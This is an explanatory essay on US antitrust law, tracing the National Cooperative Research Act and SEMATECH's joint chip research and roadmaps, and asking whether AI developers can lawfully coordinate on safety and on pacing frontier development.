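# Antitrust law, chipmakers' shared roadmaps and coordination among AI developers

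## Why rivals who plan technology together risk breaking antitrust law

United States antitrust law protects competition between businesses. It rests on three federal statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Congress wrote them in general terms and left judges to decide, case by case, which practices are illegal. As a result, a company with a new kind of plan often cannot look up whether the plan is legal.

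Technology companies run into antitrust law when they plan with competitors, for example by sharing the cost of a laboratory, agreeing on a common standard, or comparing notes on what their industry will need in ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, tells businesses that such dealings are often good for competition. But they also give rivals a chance to agree on matters that each is supposed to decide alone. American chipmakers faced this problem in the 1980s, and AI developers faced it in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together.

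### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". As the FTC explains, the Supreme Court decided long ago that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would also cover many ordinary agreements. For example, two people who form a partnership restrain trade a little because they stop competing with each other, but most partnerships are legal.

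Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to charge more, make less or delay a product does not breach it, even if customers end up worse off. Section 2, on monopolies, can reach a single dominant firm. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that an AI developer that stops work on its own raises little concern under section 1 because it has agreed with nobody. If two developers promise each other to stop, they have made an agreement, and section 1 could apply.

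An agreement between rivals can be written, spoken or inferred by courts from what the firms did. Identical behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. The FTC points out that the price of wheat rises at every farm after a drought without any farmers conspiring. Suspicion starts when rivals behave alike without an independent business reason, or when there is evidence that they talked first. Public statements can also raise suspicion, and the FTC gives the example of a company that announces it will end a price war if its rival does the same. This matters for AI developers because their chief executives have discussed the pace of development largely in essays and social media posts.

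The agreement does not have to concern prices either. The FTC lists subjects that may bring scrutiny when competitors discuss them, including prices, bids, capacity, production quotas and "R&D plans". Talking about research with a rival is not in itself an offence, but a group whose whole purpose is to compare research plans is discussing a listed subject from the start.

### Who can sue, and for how much

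Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case. The Justice Department can bring civil suits, and only it can bring criminal charges. A breach of section 1 is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors generally keep criminal charges for deliberate and clear offences such as price fixing. The FTC does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but any breach of that Act also breaches the FTC's own statute, so it can pursue the same conduct, sometimes before its own administrative judge. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their states' own antitrust laws. Private parties, meaning customers and competitors who say the conduct harmed them, bring most antitrust suits.

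Federal agencies have historically been the smaller worry for companies that plan technology together. In their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), the FTC and the Justice Department said they had brought relatively few civil cases against such collaborations in the previous two decades. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, an older guide for industry consortia on ConsortiumInfo.org, calls federal action against consortia extremely rare. Both observations are dated. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

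Rivals can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Even a favorable letter does not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing over the same arrangement. Felstead also notes that federal decisions on whom to pursue do not bind the states.

Company lawyers worry about private antitrust suits because of the sums at stake. *Suits by persons injured* (2024), the relevant statute in Justia's edition of the US Code, entitles a successful plaintiff to treble damages, or "threefold the damages by him sustained", plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The FTC explains that treble damages are meant to give private parties enough reason to take on expensive litigation.

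Suppose four companies make an illegal agreement that costs their customers $100 million. The court would award the customers $300 million plus their legal fees. They could collect the whole amount from any one of the four, minus whatever the others had already paid in settlements. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company that pays has no right under federal law to recover a share from the others. A firm can therefore owe far more than it gained from the agreement. To encourage joint research, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, whose main incentive was to limit plaintiffs to their actual damages.

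### The per se rule, the rule of reason and ancillary restraints

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which of two tests the court applies.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements between rivals without hearing any justification. Price fixing is the standard case. The FTC gives the example of competing optometrists who, as a group, refused to join a vision care network unless it paid more for treating its patients. The network eventually raised its rates, and the FTC treated this as illegal price fixing. Defendants in such a case can't justify themselves by arguing that the prices were reasonable or that they had to act together to avoid ruinous competition, so their only real defence is that there was no agreement.

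The FTC treats output restrictions like price fixing, because a smaller supply pushes up the price. An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. The FTC once challenged a group of oil importers who had agreed to stop supplying lubricants to Puerto Rico. It alleged that the agreement was unlawful, even though the importers had a political aim, which was to get the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee.

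Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the order of proof in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show some benefit to competition, such as a lower cost or a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. These cases take years and require a great deal of economic evidence, and many plaintiffs fail at the first step.

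Challenges under the rule of reason sometimes succeed. The Indiana Federation of Dentists, a trade association, required its members to withhold patients' x-rays from insurance companies. The Supreme Court ruled against the federation in 1986. It applied the rule of reason because, unlike in a traditional boycott, the dentists were not trying to shut out a competitor. It considered the federation's market power, its members' common interests and the fact that the rule was compulsory.

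Under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition and have no general authority to ask whether an agreement is good for the world. A cheaper product easily qualifies as such a benefit, but protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product is hard to count as one. Much of the legal dispute over AI is about this difficulty.

Many useful projects depend on some limit on competition. Someone buying a bakery, for example, may refuse to go ahead unless the seller promises not to open another one across the street. William Howard Taft, then an appeals court judge, gave the classic account of such promises in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). A limit on competition can stand if it is subordinate, or "ancillary", to a lawful main purpose and goes no further than that purpose requires. These ancillary restraints are exempt from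 the per se rule, and courts judge them together with the project they serve.

In technology, the main purpose of an agreement between rivals is often to run a shared laboratory. Two manufacturers that develop a new material together may reasonably agree to keep each other's secrets, and perhaps not to work on the same material with a third firm until the project ends. If they also agree on what to charge for the products they already sell, the laboratory will not protect them from liability, because it could run without that clause. Lawyers call an agreement with no such project behind it a "naked" restraint. The hard cases involve a real project and a dispute over how much restraint it needs.

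### What a chip roadmap is, and why it looks two ways

A chip industry roadmap is a published table of the technical targets that the industry expects to need each year, with the obstacles to each. One row might show how the width of the narrowest lines on a chip must shrink over the next fifteen years. Some entries carry a warning that nobody yet knows how to manufacture to that specification. Engineers from competing chipmakers drew up these tables together, while many of their companies were also sharing research through consortia such as SEMATECH.

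Chipmakers have a practical reason to plan together. A chip factory depends on machines and materials from many separate suppliers, who must start work years before anyone needs the result. A machine that prints finer patterns is of little use without a chemical coating fine enough to take them, and a different company makes the coating. If each chipmaker kept its timetable secret, suppliers would have to guess, and some would guess wrong. A public table lets them all aim at the same year without any chipmaker revealing the design of its next product.

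The same table can look alarming to an antitrust lawyer. Chipmakers compete largely by reaching the next, smaller generation of chip before their rivals, and here those rivals have together written down a date for it. If every company treats the date as a forecast and tries to beat it, the table probably speeds up progress, because suppliers will be ready sooner. But if the companies understand among themselves that none of them will move before that date, customers lose the benefit of competition, and the companies are restricting output of products that do not exist yet. The table would look the same in both cases, so a court would have to find out what the companies had promised one another and whether each had stayed free to go faster.

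Another risk is that the people writing shared technical documents will shut out a technology they dislike. *Laws, Cases and Regulations* recounts how steel interests packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to vote down a proposal that would have let builders use plastic conduit, the piping for electrical wires, as well as steel. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel side in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Courts do not regard industry groups as inherently guilty, though. That same year, a federal appeals court remarked in a case about the American Petroleum Institute that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy".

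### The question AI developers have raised

Congress gave American firms, including chipmakers, some legal room to do research together, and AI developers now want to know whether they can have similar room. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging". He asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for a waiver, and within a week four subscribers had sued. The chipmakers' experience is an obvious but imperfect precedent,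 because they pooled their research in order to move faster. Some of what AI developers propose is similar, such as joint testing or sharing information about dangerous flaws. But a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow, pause or cap their work, has the opposite aim, and on its face it resembles the output restrictions that courts treat most harshly.

Opinion in 2026 falls roughly into three camps. Some lawyers think existing law already allows a good deal of safety cooperation. One of them, Evan Miller, finds more room for it in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than the argument over a waiver would suggest. Others want Congress or the agencies to grant narrow, explicit protection. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.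 A third group does not want competitors to set the pace of AI under legal protection at all. Its members range from the Republican senator Josh Hawley to Hanley and Rao, who call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

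## What the 1984 Act and its later extensions protect

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended in 1993 and 2004, gives cooperating businesses three protections in antitrust cases. Courts must apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. Plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses if the businesses notified the government of their project in time. Businesses that win can recover their legal fees if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous. The Act does not exempt these businesses from antitrust law, so the Justice Department, a state or a customer can still sue, and a court can still find that the project harmed competition and order its members to pay damages.

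### How the 1984 Act came about

By the early 1980s American manufacturers were losing ground abroad. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, published two years after the Act, reports that the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Members of Congress pointed to Japan, whose trade ministry could approve joint research projects and exempt the participants from antitrust law. They suspected that antitrust law was keeping American companies from doing joint research.

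The law was less strict than that suggests. No court had found joint research illegal in itself, and the Justice Department had never brought criminal charges over it. In 1980 the department published a guide to reduce companies' uncertainty. The guide said the department would consider the type of research, the companies taking part, the industry and any side restrictions on the members, and concluded that companies could lawfully do a good deal of joint research. But it bound neither the courts nor the department.

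Side restrictions on joint research had already led to antitrust suits in two cases. The government sued the major carmakers over a joint program to develop pollution controls, alleging that they had an incentive to delay because the devices would raise their costs without raising demand. The carmakers settled in 1969 and accepted a ban on conspiring to obstruct the technology. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), Kodak had worked with Sylvania and General Electric on new camera flashes and made both promise to keep their inventions from other camera makers. General Electric had kept its flash off the market for two years to suit Kodak. A federal appeals court held that joint development is not illegal per se, but it found enough evidence for a jury to find the secrecy terms illegal.

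Supporters of a new law could point to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company in Austin, Texas, with more than twenty shareholders, including Control Data, Kodak, Boeing and National Semiconductor. In December 1982 the Justice Department told MCC that it would not challenge its formation, though it would review the individual research programs later. The next month Joseph Alioto, a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer, wrote to the chairmen of the member companies threatening to sue. MCC's founders told Congress that many companies hesitated to join for fear of liability. The members nevertheless invested $600 million. Control Data estimated that its $14 million would give it access, within three years, to research costing about $119 million.

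Over eighteen months the House and Senate judiciary committees considered ten bills, and MCC's founders or its president, Admiral Bobby Inman, appeared at nearly every hearing. A Commerce Department official testified that no lawyer at a major company would let the chief executive risk treble damages on pooled research. Justice Department officials agreed that legal uncertainty was discouraging ventures, but they could not name one that antitrust law had kept from forming. Several law professors objected that the law already permitted joint research, and Congress largely ignored them. The House passed its version 417 to 0 and the Senate passed its own 97 to 0. A conference committee reconciled the two, and President Reagan signed the Act on October 11, 1984.

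### The activities that count as a joint venture

In the amended statute, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), a joint venture is a "group of activities" that two or more parties carry out for certain purposes. They do not have to form a company. Even an attempt to make a contract can count. The purposes, which section 4301(a) of title 15 of the US Code lists, are:

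- theoretical analysis, experiments or the systematic study of observable facts;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- turning scientific findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing prototypes;
- producing a product, process or service;
- testing in connection with that production;
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information.

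The 1984 Act covered only research, and Congress added production in 1993. A venture may also run its own facilities, apply for patents and license its results. Of the activities the Act lists, exchanging information comes closest to writing a chip roadmap, since contributors pool technical knowledge without necessarily running any experiments together.

### The conduct that the definition excludes

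Section 4301(b) excludes eight kinds of conduct from the Act's definition of a joint venture. Excluded conduct loses the Act's protection and falls under ordinary antitrust law, but it is not automatically illegal, and in some cases a court will still apply the rule of reason. Suppose three chipmakers set up a joint laboratory to develop a new light-sensitive coating for silicon wafers and later manufacture the coating together. The exclusions would affect them as follows, in statutory order.

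1. Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it. The three can discuss what the laboratory costs to run, but they have no protection if they compare prices for the chips that each already sells.
2. Agreements about how a member markets, distributes or provides any product. The chipmakers can divide the finished coating among themselves and license the patents. An agreement on the terms for selling the coating to outsiders has no protection.
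3. Agreements that restrict or require a member's other research, or the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions from outside the venture. There is an exception for terms that are reasonably necessary to stop anyone misappropriating confidential information. The chipmakers might therefore keep a member from carrying the formula into a competing project, but they could not use the Act to protect a promise to stop all other work on coatings.
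4. Dividing a market with a competitor, for example by giving one chipmaker the car industry and another the phone industry.
5. Exchanging information about production outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably requires it.
6. Agreements that restrict, require or otherwise involve production outside the venture. If the three agree to make fewer chips at their own factories, the joint laboratory gives them no cover.
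7. Using existing facilities for the venture's production, unless they will be making a new product or using a new technology. The coating is new, so the chipmakers could make it in an old plant.
8. Any other restriction on what members do alone or with others, unless the venture reasonably requires it.

Under the Act's exclusions, members can defend an exchange of cost or production data by showing that the venture reasonably needs it, but they cannot use that defense for agreements on marketing, outside production or the division of markets, however useful those agreements are to the project. The Act protects a limit on members' other research only if it guards confidential information, so a pause on AI developers' separate work would be hard to fit within the Act.

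Congress wanted to keep cooperation on research from spreading into decisions about price and output. Wright describes how four manufacturers of centrifugal pumps won the Justice Department's approval for joint research in 1985, even though they made up the whole American industry. To keep the venture to research, they hired an independent contractor to run it and chose a board whose members had no responsibility for pricing or marketing. The board also had to keep records of all meetings and telephone calls.

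### What a court weighs under the Act

Under section 4302, courts must judge whether a covered venture's conduct is reasonable and may not treat it as illegal per se. They must consider its effects on competition in research and development markets as well as product markets. The rule also applies under state laws similar to the federal antitrust laws, and it applies whether or not the venture has notified the government.

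Defining a market for research takes some work because the labs may not have sold anything yet. The conference committee report, which Congress wrote partly to guide judges, therefore defines the market as the companies with the ability and incentive to do comparable research. A company can belong to this market without selling a rival product. The Justice Department planned to calculate each company's share from its research spending, adjusted for skill, since two companies can spend the same amount and get very different results.

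The conference report identifies four ways in which a venture may harm competition, one of which is by including too many of the companies capable of doing the work. If they all join a single project, none of them fears being beaten by a rival, and one wrong choice of method can hold back the whole industry. William Baxter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, testified that a venture with only 15 to 20 percent of a research market was unlikely to do harm. The report takes a similar view of a venture that leaves room for four or five others of equal size. There is no fixed limit, though, and a venture may include an entire industry if it could not work efficiently otherwise.

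A venture can also do harm by leaving companies out. If an efficient laboratory needs the resources of 51 percent of the market, the remaining companies could not build a second one, so the members might have to admit them. The report treats spillover into the pricing or output of existing products as another likely harm. It also covers agreements to slow the pace of innovation or to unreasonably discourage use of the venture's results, which in Wright's summary would be "highly anticompetitive". The members can answer any of these charges with evidence of benefits to competition, such as economies of scale or skills that no single member had, but a venture that meets every term of the definition can still lose an antitrust case.

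### Damages and legal fees

Section 4303 contains the main reward for notifying the government, which is lower damages. If a plaintiff proves a loss of $100 million, members who filed a notification owe $100 million plus interest and the plaintiff's costs, instead of the usual $300 million plus costs.

The interest runs from the earliest date on which the plaintiff can prove an injury until the judgment, unless the court finds this unjust. At an illustrative 4 percent simple interest over five years, it would add $20 million. The notified venture would then owe $120 million before costs, $180 million less than it would without notification. A smaller member may have to pay the whole $120 million alone, which is still a large sum for it.

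The limit also covers suits by state attorneys general and claims under state antitrust law. It applies only if the harmful conduct falls within the scope of the notification and the plaintiff sued after the notification took effect. It does not protect members whose conduct violates an earlier court order against the same conduct in a joint venture.

Under section 4304, a plaintiff who substantially wins recovers its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. A defendant who wins recovers them only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". The original House bill would have routinely awarded fees to whichever side won. Congress softened the bill to avoid deterring people with honest claims, whose lawsuits help enforce the antitrust laws. Like the rule of reason, the fee provision applies with or without notification.

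Limiting damages does not remove every motive for suing. Wright gives the example of Chrysler, which sued to challenge a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota to build small cars in America. Chrysler won some concessions and dropped the suit one day before it announced a similar venture with Mitsubishi. A competitor who mainly wants to delay a project may not care much whether damages are single or treble.

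### How a venture notifies the government

Notification is voluntary. Under section 4305, any member may notify both the Justice Department and the FTC on the venture's behalf within 90 days of signing a written agreement to form it. The notification must identify the members and describe the venture's "nature and objectives". If the venture will produce something, the notification must also give the nationality of the members and of whoever controls them.

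One of the agencies must then publish a short notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official daily journal, within 30 days. The damages limit takes effect on publication, or at the end of the 30 days if the agencies are late. If the three chipmakers sign on March 1 and file on May 1, they meet their May 30 deadline and their protection begins by May 31. A customer who sues on May 10, before the notice appears, can still claim treble damages.

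Members decide how much to disclose, but a description that is too vague does not qualify. The conference report gives "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example. If the description is too narrow, the damages limit will not cover anything outside it. Members must file again when they take on new kinds of work or when the membership changes. If they fail to report a new member within 90 days, the whole venture, including its original members, loses its protection from treble damages.

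According to the chapter on the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* in the Justice Department's staff manual, staff check each filing for grounds for a preliminary antitrust inquiry and prepare a public notice whether or not they open one. The members have two working days to object to the draft notice. If they cannot agree with the department on the wording, they may withdraw the filing before publication, but they then lose the damages limit. Details that are not in the published notice stay confidential and are exempt from freedom of information requests.

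Publication does not mean that the agencies have approved the venture or certified that it is lawful, and neither side in a lawsuit may use the agencies' handling of the notification as evidence of whether the members broke the law. Members who want the government's view can ask for a business review letter, and some ventures have done so as well as filing a notification.

### Joint production and the 1993 amendments

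The 1984 Act covered joint research and development but not joint manufacturing of the resulting products. By 1989 several industries were asking for broader protection. *High-Definition Television*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that antitrust rules were obstructing joint ventures and noted that some of the bills then before Congress would help only makers of high-definition television.

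Seven American electronics companies, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, announced U.S. Memories in June 1989. They wanted to mass-produce memory chips and reduce the computer industry's dependence on Japanese suppliers. The project collapsed in January 1990, when too few computer makers were willing to invest. Memory chips had become cheaper and easier to buy by then, and the project seems to have failed for lack of money, not because of antitrust law. It is therefore weak evidence that companies needed a change in the statute.

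Congress took several years to act. *Antitrust and International Competitiveness* (Stockdale, 1993) traces the unsuccessful bills, some of which would have gone much further than the 1984 Act. One would have created a safe harbour for production ventures whose members lacked market power. Another would have let the antitrust agencies certify a venture, freeing it from all antitrust penalties and damages. In 1990 the House passed a milder bill that only extended the 1984 Act to production, but no bill reached the Senate floor. The Senate passed a similar bill in the next Congress, but the House adjourned without acting on it.

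Stockdale opposed the extension. He argued that the case for favoring joint research depends on the fact that other companies can often copy the results at low cost, and a company that cannot keep the full reward will invest too little. A joint laboratory helps, in his account, because its members agree to share the cost before there is anything to copy. He thought joint production had smaller benefits and greater drawbacks, and warned that relaxing the law might encourage production consortia with substantial market power. He added that courts already judged legitimate production ventures under the rule of reason and that companies were increasingly forming them.

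Congress extended the Act in June 1993. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress found that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived" to discourage cooperation that helps competition. It offered the amendments as a clarification.

Congress also attached conditions to the damages limit for production ventures (15 U.S.C. § 4306). The main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Everyone who controls a member must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans who join production ventures at least as favorably as its own nationals. Under the Justice Department's manual, which counts treaty obligations as part of a country's law, most countries qualify. An earlier House bill would have denied protection to any venture with more than 30 percent foreign ownership. A production venture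 that fails the conditions loses the damages limit but keeps the rule of reason and the fee provision.

### Standards bodies and the 2004 amendments

The 2004 amendments concern organizations that write technical standards, such as the specifications that let one company's equipment work with another's. Federal agencies had come to rely on these private standards, which had replaced thousands of the government's own specifications. Congress found that standards bodies were vulnerable to being named as codefendants in antitrust suits. They were unlikely to lose, but many had little money for a defense, and Congress worried that they would cut back on their work.

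A standards body qualifies if its procedures are open, balance the participants' interests, and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. Courts then judge its standards work under the rule of reason, and it can limit the damages it might owe by filing a notification within 90 days of starting to develop a standard. The protection does not cover setting prices, dividing markets, or exchanging price and cost data that the standard does not reasonably require.

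This protection does not cover the companies whose engineers sit on the committees. The definition of a standards body excludes the parties who take part in it, and under a separate clause the 2004 law does not change how antitrust law treats them. If a court finds a violation, the damages limit does not help a participant who works outside the organization and belongs to a line of business likely to benefit directly from the standard. In a case like the plastic conduit dispute in *Allied Tube*, the association could now limit its damages but the steel company could not. Companies that write a standard together might still try to show that their work is itself a joint venture, but it would have to meet the definition of one and fall outside the exclusions.

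The distinction makes sense given Congress's finding that standards bodies do not profit from antitrust violations in the standards process. A company that sells the winning technology does profit. But the distinction also means that an open committee with good procedures will not by itself protect competitors who agree on a standard from treble damages.

### The complaint that the Act changed little

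Wright concluded in 1986 that the Act had largely "merely codified existing antitrust doctrine". Courts were already moving toward the rule of reason for joint ventures, and none had condemned joint research under the per se rule. Companies still could not tell in advance how a court would weigh a particular project, because the rule of reason depends on the facts of each case. In a survey of economists that Wright reports, 85 percent expected the Act to lead to more joint research, though the most common view was that the increase would be trivial. Forty-six percent expected the Act to make American firms less competitive, because it would let them get away with practices such as price fixing.

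The argument for the Act is that companies needed predictable damages more than new doctrine. Wright notes that the damages limit was new law, although the sponsors described the Act as a clarification. Baxter and the Reagan administration had argued that a court might mistakenly condemn a useful venture because it failed to see the benefits, and that treble damages would multiply the cost of the error. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 5 percent chance of a mistaken verdict with damages of $100 million before trebling. The expected cost is $15 million under the ordinary rule and $5 million with a notification, leaving aside interest and fees. The lower figure may make the project worthwhile even though the chance of losing is the same.

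That reasoning is sound, but the size of the benefit depends on the chance of losing in court. For ordinary joint research, which courts had never condemned in itself, that chance was already small, so the saving is modest. The saving grows as the conduct becomes riskier, but section 4301(b) excludes most of the riskiest conduct, such as agreements on prices, on outside production or on members' other research. The Act therefore does the most for ventures whose members have a real project and have kept clear of the exclusions, but are large enough that a plaintiff might plausibly win under the rule of reason.

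## How chipmakers shared research and technical targets

American chipmakers set up their first joint research body before Congress passed the 1984 Act. In 1987 they founded SEMATECH, a partly federally funded consortium, and used the Act to limit the damages its members might owe. Their best-known shared document, the industry roadmap, seems never to have had that protection. In each case the companies tried to share manufacturing knowledge without revealing which chips they would sell, how many, at what price or to whom.

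### Japan's example and the Semiconductor Research Corporation

The Americans took the idea of joint research largely from Japan. In the late 1970s, Japanese chipmakers worked together on the VLSI projects, named after very-large-scale integration, the packing of huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) reports that observers in both countries believed the projects had greatly advanced Japan's chipmakers, though there is also a later revisionist account. The belief was persuasive because American companies that made chips mainly for sale had seen their share of the world market fall from 57 percent in 1981 to 43 percent in 1986, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), a report for a federal advisory council. By 1986 only two of these companies still made dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chips in computers.

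The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the industry's trade association, was founded in 1977, and its first large technical project was the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC). *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia 1997) gives 1981 as the year SRC was formed, though 1982 is the more usual date. SRC contracts with universities for research and monitors the work. SEMATECH later sent about $10 million a year through SRC to university centers that studied production problems several years ahead.

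This arrangement raises about as few antitrust concerns as cooperation between rivals can. University scientists do the work, so the members don't have to show one another their factories or product plans, and they can still do any research they like on their own. SRC's founders went ahead with only ordinary antitrust law to rely on.

### SEMATECH's members, money and rules

University research did little for the factories, where the Americans were furthest behind. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel said that Japanese companies got 98 percent of their wafers, the silicon discs that each carry hundreds of chips, to the end of the production line. American companies managed 80 to 90 percent. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged the other American companies to work on the problem together.

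The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) set up a task force in 1986, and the companies incorporated SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", as a nonprofit in August 1987. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists the fourteen members in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989): AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, IBM, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. SEMATECH admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away NEC, a Japanese chipmaker with a plant in the United States.

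The budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department contributed $100 million of it, and the members had to cover at least half. According to Flamm and Wang, dues were originally 1 percent of a member's chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 percent of the total private contribution. With that total at $100 million, a company with $500 million in chip sales owed $5 million, and one with $3 billion owed the maximum of $15 million. Members committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving.

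Each member had a vote on SEMATECH's board. The Defense Department and SEMI/SEMATECH, a separate body for American suppliers of equipment and materials, also had representatives on it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, signed the government's agreement with SEMATECH in May 1988, after the consortium promised to set clearer milestones and do more of its research elsewhere. Other federal supervision was weaker. Congress had created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but GAO found in November 1989 that the council had yet to meet because the Defense Secretary had not proposed its seven business members.

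Federal support lasted until fiscal 1996 and totaled about $850 million, by Moore's count. Clark McFadden of the law firm Dewey Ballantine, who chaired the symposium panel, thought the companies would probably not have formed SEMATECH without the government, even if there had been no antitrust obstacles. He thought public money gave the project urgency and made most companies feel they had to join.

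SEMATECH exceeded the 15 to 20 percent share of a research market that Baxter had thought fairly safe. Flamm and Wang cite a claim that its members always had at least 75 percent of American chip sales before foreign companies joined. Its share looks smaller when measured by research spending. Webre (1987) of the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* that American chipmakers spent $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research and their equipment suppliers another $500 million. The $250 million a year then planned for SEMATECH would have been about a quarter of the new total. Its members also kept their own laboratories, so they could still compete in research.

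### From a shared production line to the suppliers' machines

SEMATECH's founders planned to improve the whole process of making chips. In the plan Webre reviewed, SEMATECH would build a production line to prove new techniques, and its members would do the full-scale manufacturing in their own factories. Members would get the results first, and other companies could license them after a delay. Over three generations of the work, the lines in a chip's circuits would narrow from 0.8 microns to 0.5 and then to 0.35. A micron is a millionth of a meter, and narrower lines let a company fit more components on a chip.

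SEMATECH's production line was a disappointment. The consortium planned to run one memory process from IBM and another from AT&T, but Moore recalled that some members expected to take home the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The consortium also found that it could make few improvements without running a factory at full volume. In 1989 it scaled back the first phase and reorganized its staff into teams that developed particular kinds of equipment.

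Mayer counted about 500 equipment makers in the United States, most with annual sales below $10 million and many with a single product. Chipmakers had kept these suppliers at a distance, partly to protect circuit designs, so a small company might spend years developing a machine without seeing how it performed in a customer's factory. SEMATECH gave suppliers performance targets at the start, shared the development cost and tested their prototypes. In 1992 it adopted a new long-range plan that put more emphasis on shortening the time between technology generations, and three members left that year. Economists still disagree about how much the consortium added to the industry's research.

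The change also made SEMATECH easier to defend under antitrust law, because a company's recipe for making chips can be its main advantage over rivals, whereas rivals can buy the same machine from the same supplier. But it created a different risk, since most of the big American customers for chipmaking equipment were now deciding together which machines to support, and a small supplier they passed over could lose much of its market. SEMI/SEMATECH's stated purposes included securing for its members a "fair, open, cooperative, and competitive opportunity" to take part.

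### Where the precompetitive line fell

The industry called this kind of research "precompetitive", meaning that companies do it before they start competing with one another. Mayer called it "generic technology", meaning knowledge about how to make chips in general rather than about particular designs. SEMATECH's rules put this distinction into practice. Its charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws barred it from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced their products.

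SEMATECH's engineers could discuss how often a machine broke down, how to keep dust off a wafer, or what a new etching process must achieve. They could not properly discuss when Intel would launch its next processor, what Micron charged for memory, how much new factory space Motorola was planning, or which customers Texas Instruments was pursuing. Those subjects bear directly on price and supply, and knowing a rival's capacity especially helps companies that want to keep prices up. Several of the world's memory makers later pleaded guilty to fixing prices.

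The ban on selling chips also kept SEMATECH within the 1984 Act, which did not yet cover commercial production. The Act could cover a pilot line but not a factory that sold its output, such as the one U.S. Memories planned.

Precompetitive research could still be very close to the market. SEMATECH was proving its methods on real types of memory chip and had a target date for each generation. Mayer thought it would reach 0.35 microns in 1993, three years before most American chip sellers would have managed alone and six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign companies. Even a six-month lead was substantial in this industry. The limit on cooperation therefore concerned which subjects companies discussed, and a commercially urgent project could still be permitted.

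Members' own caution helped limit what they shared. William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, recalled in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one engineer's company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". By September 1989, 181 employees of member companies were working at SEMATECH, typically for two years, and each would return to their company knowing a good deal about rivals' engineers.

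SEMATECH agreed not to hire any of these engineers permanently without the consent of the company that had sent them. Without that promise, companies would have had reason to send their weaker engineers. An agreement among employers not to hire one another's staff can break section 1, but this one was ancillary to a real project.

### How the industry wrote its roadmaps

The first chip roadmaps grew out of SEMATECH's need to decide what to work on. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), written by two SEMATECH executives, describes workshops that began in June 1987, when about twenty planners from the future member companies picked some thirty topics for detailed study. One was lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a wafer with light.

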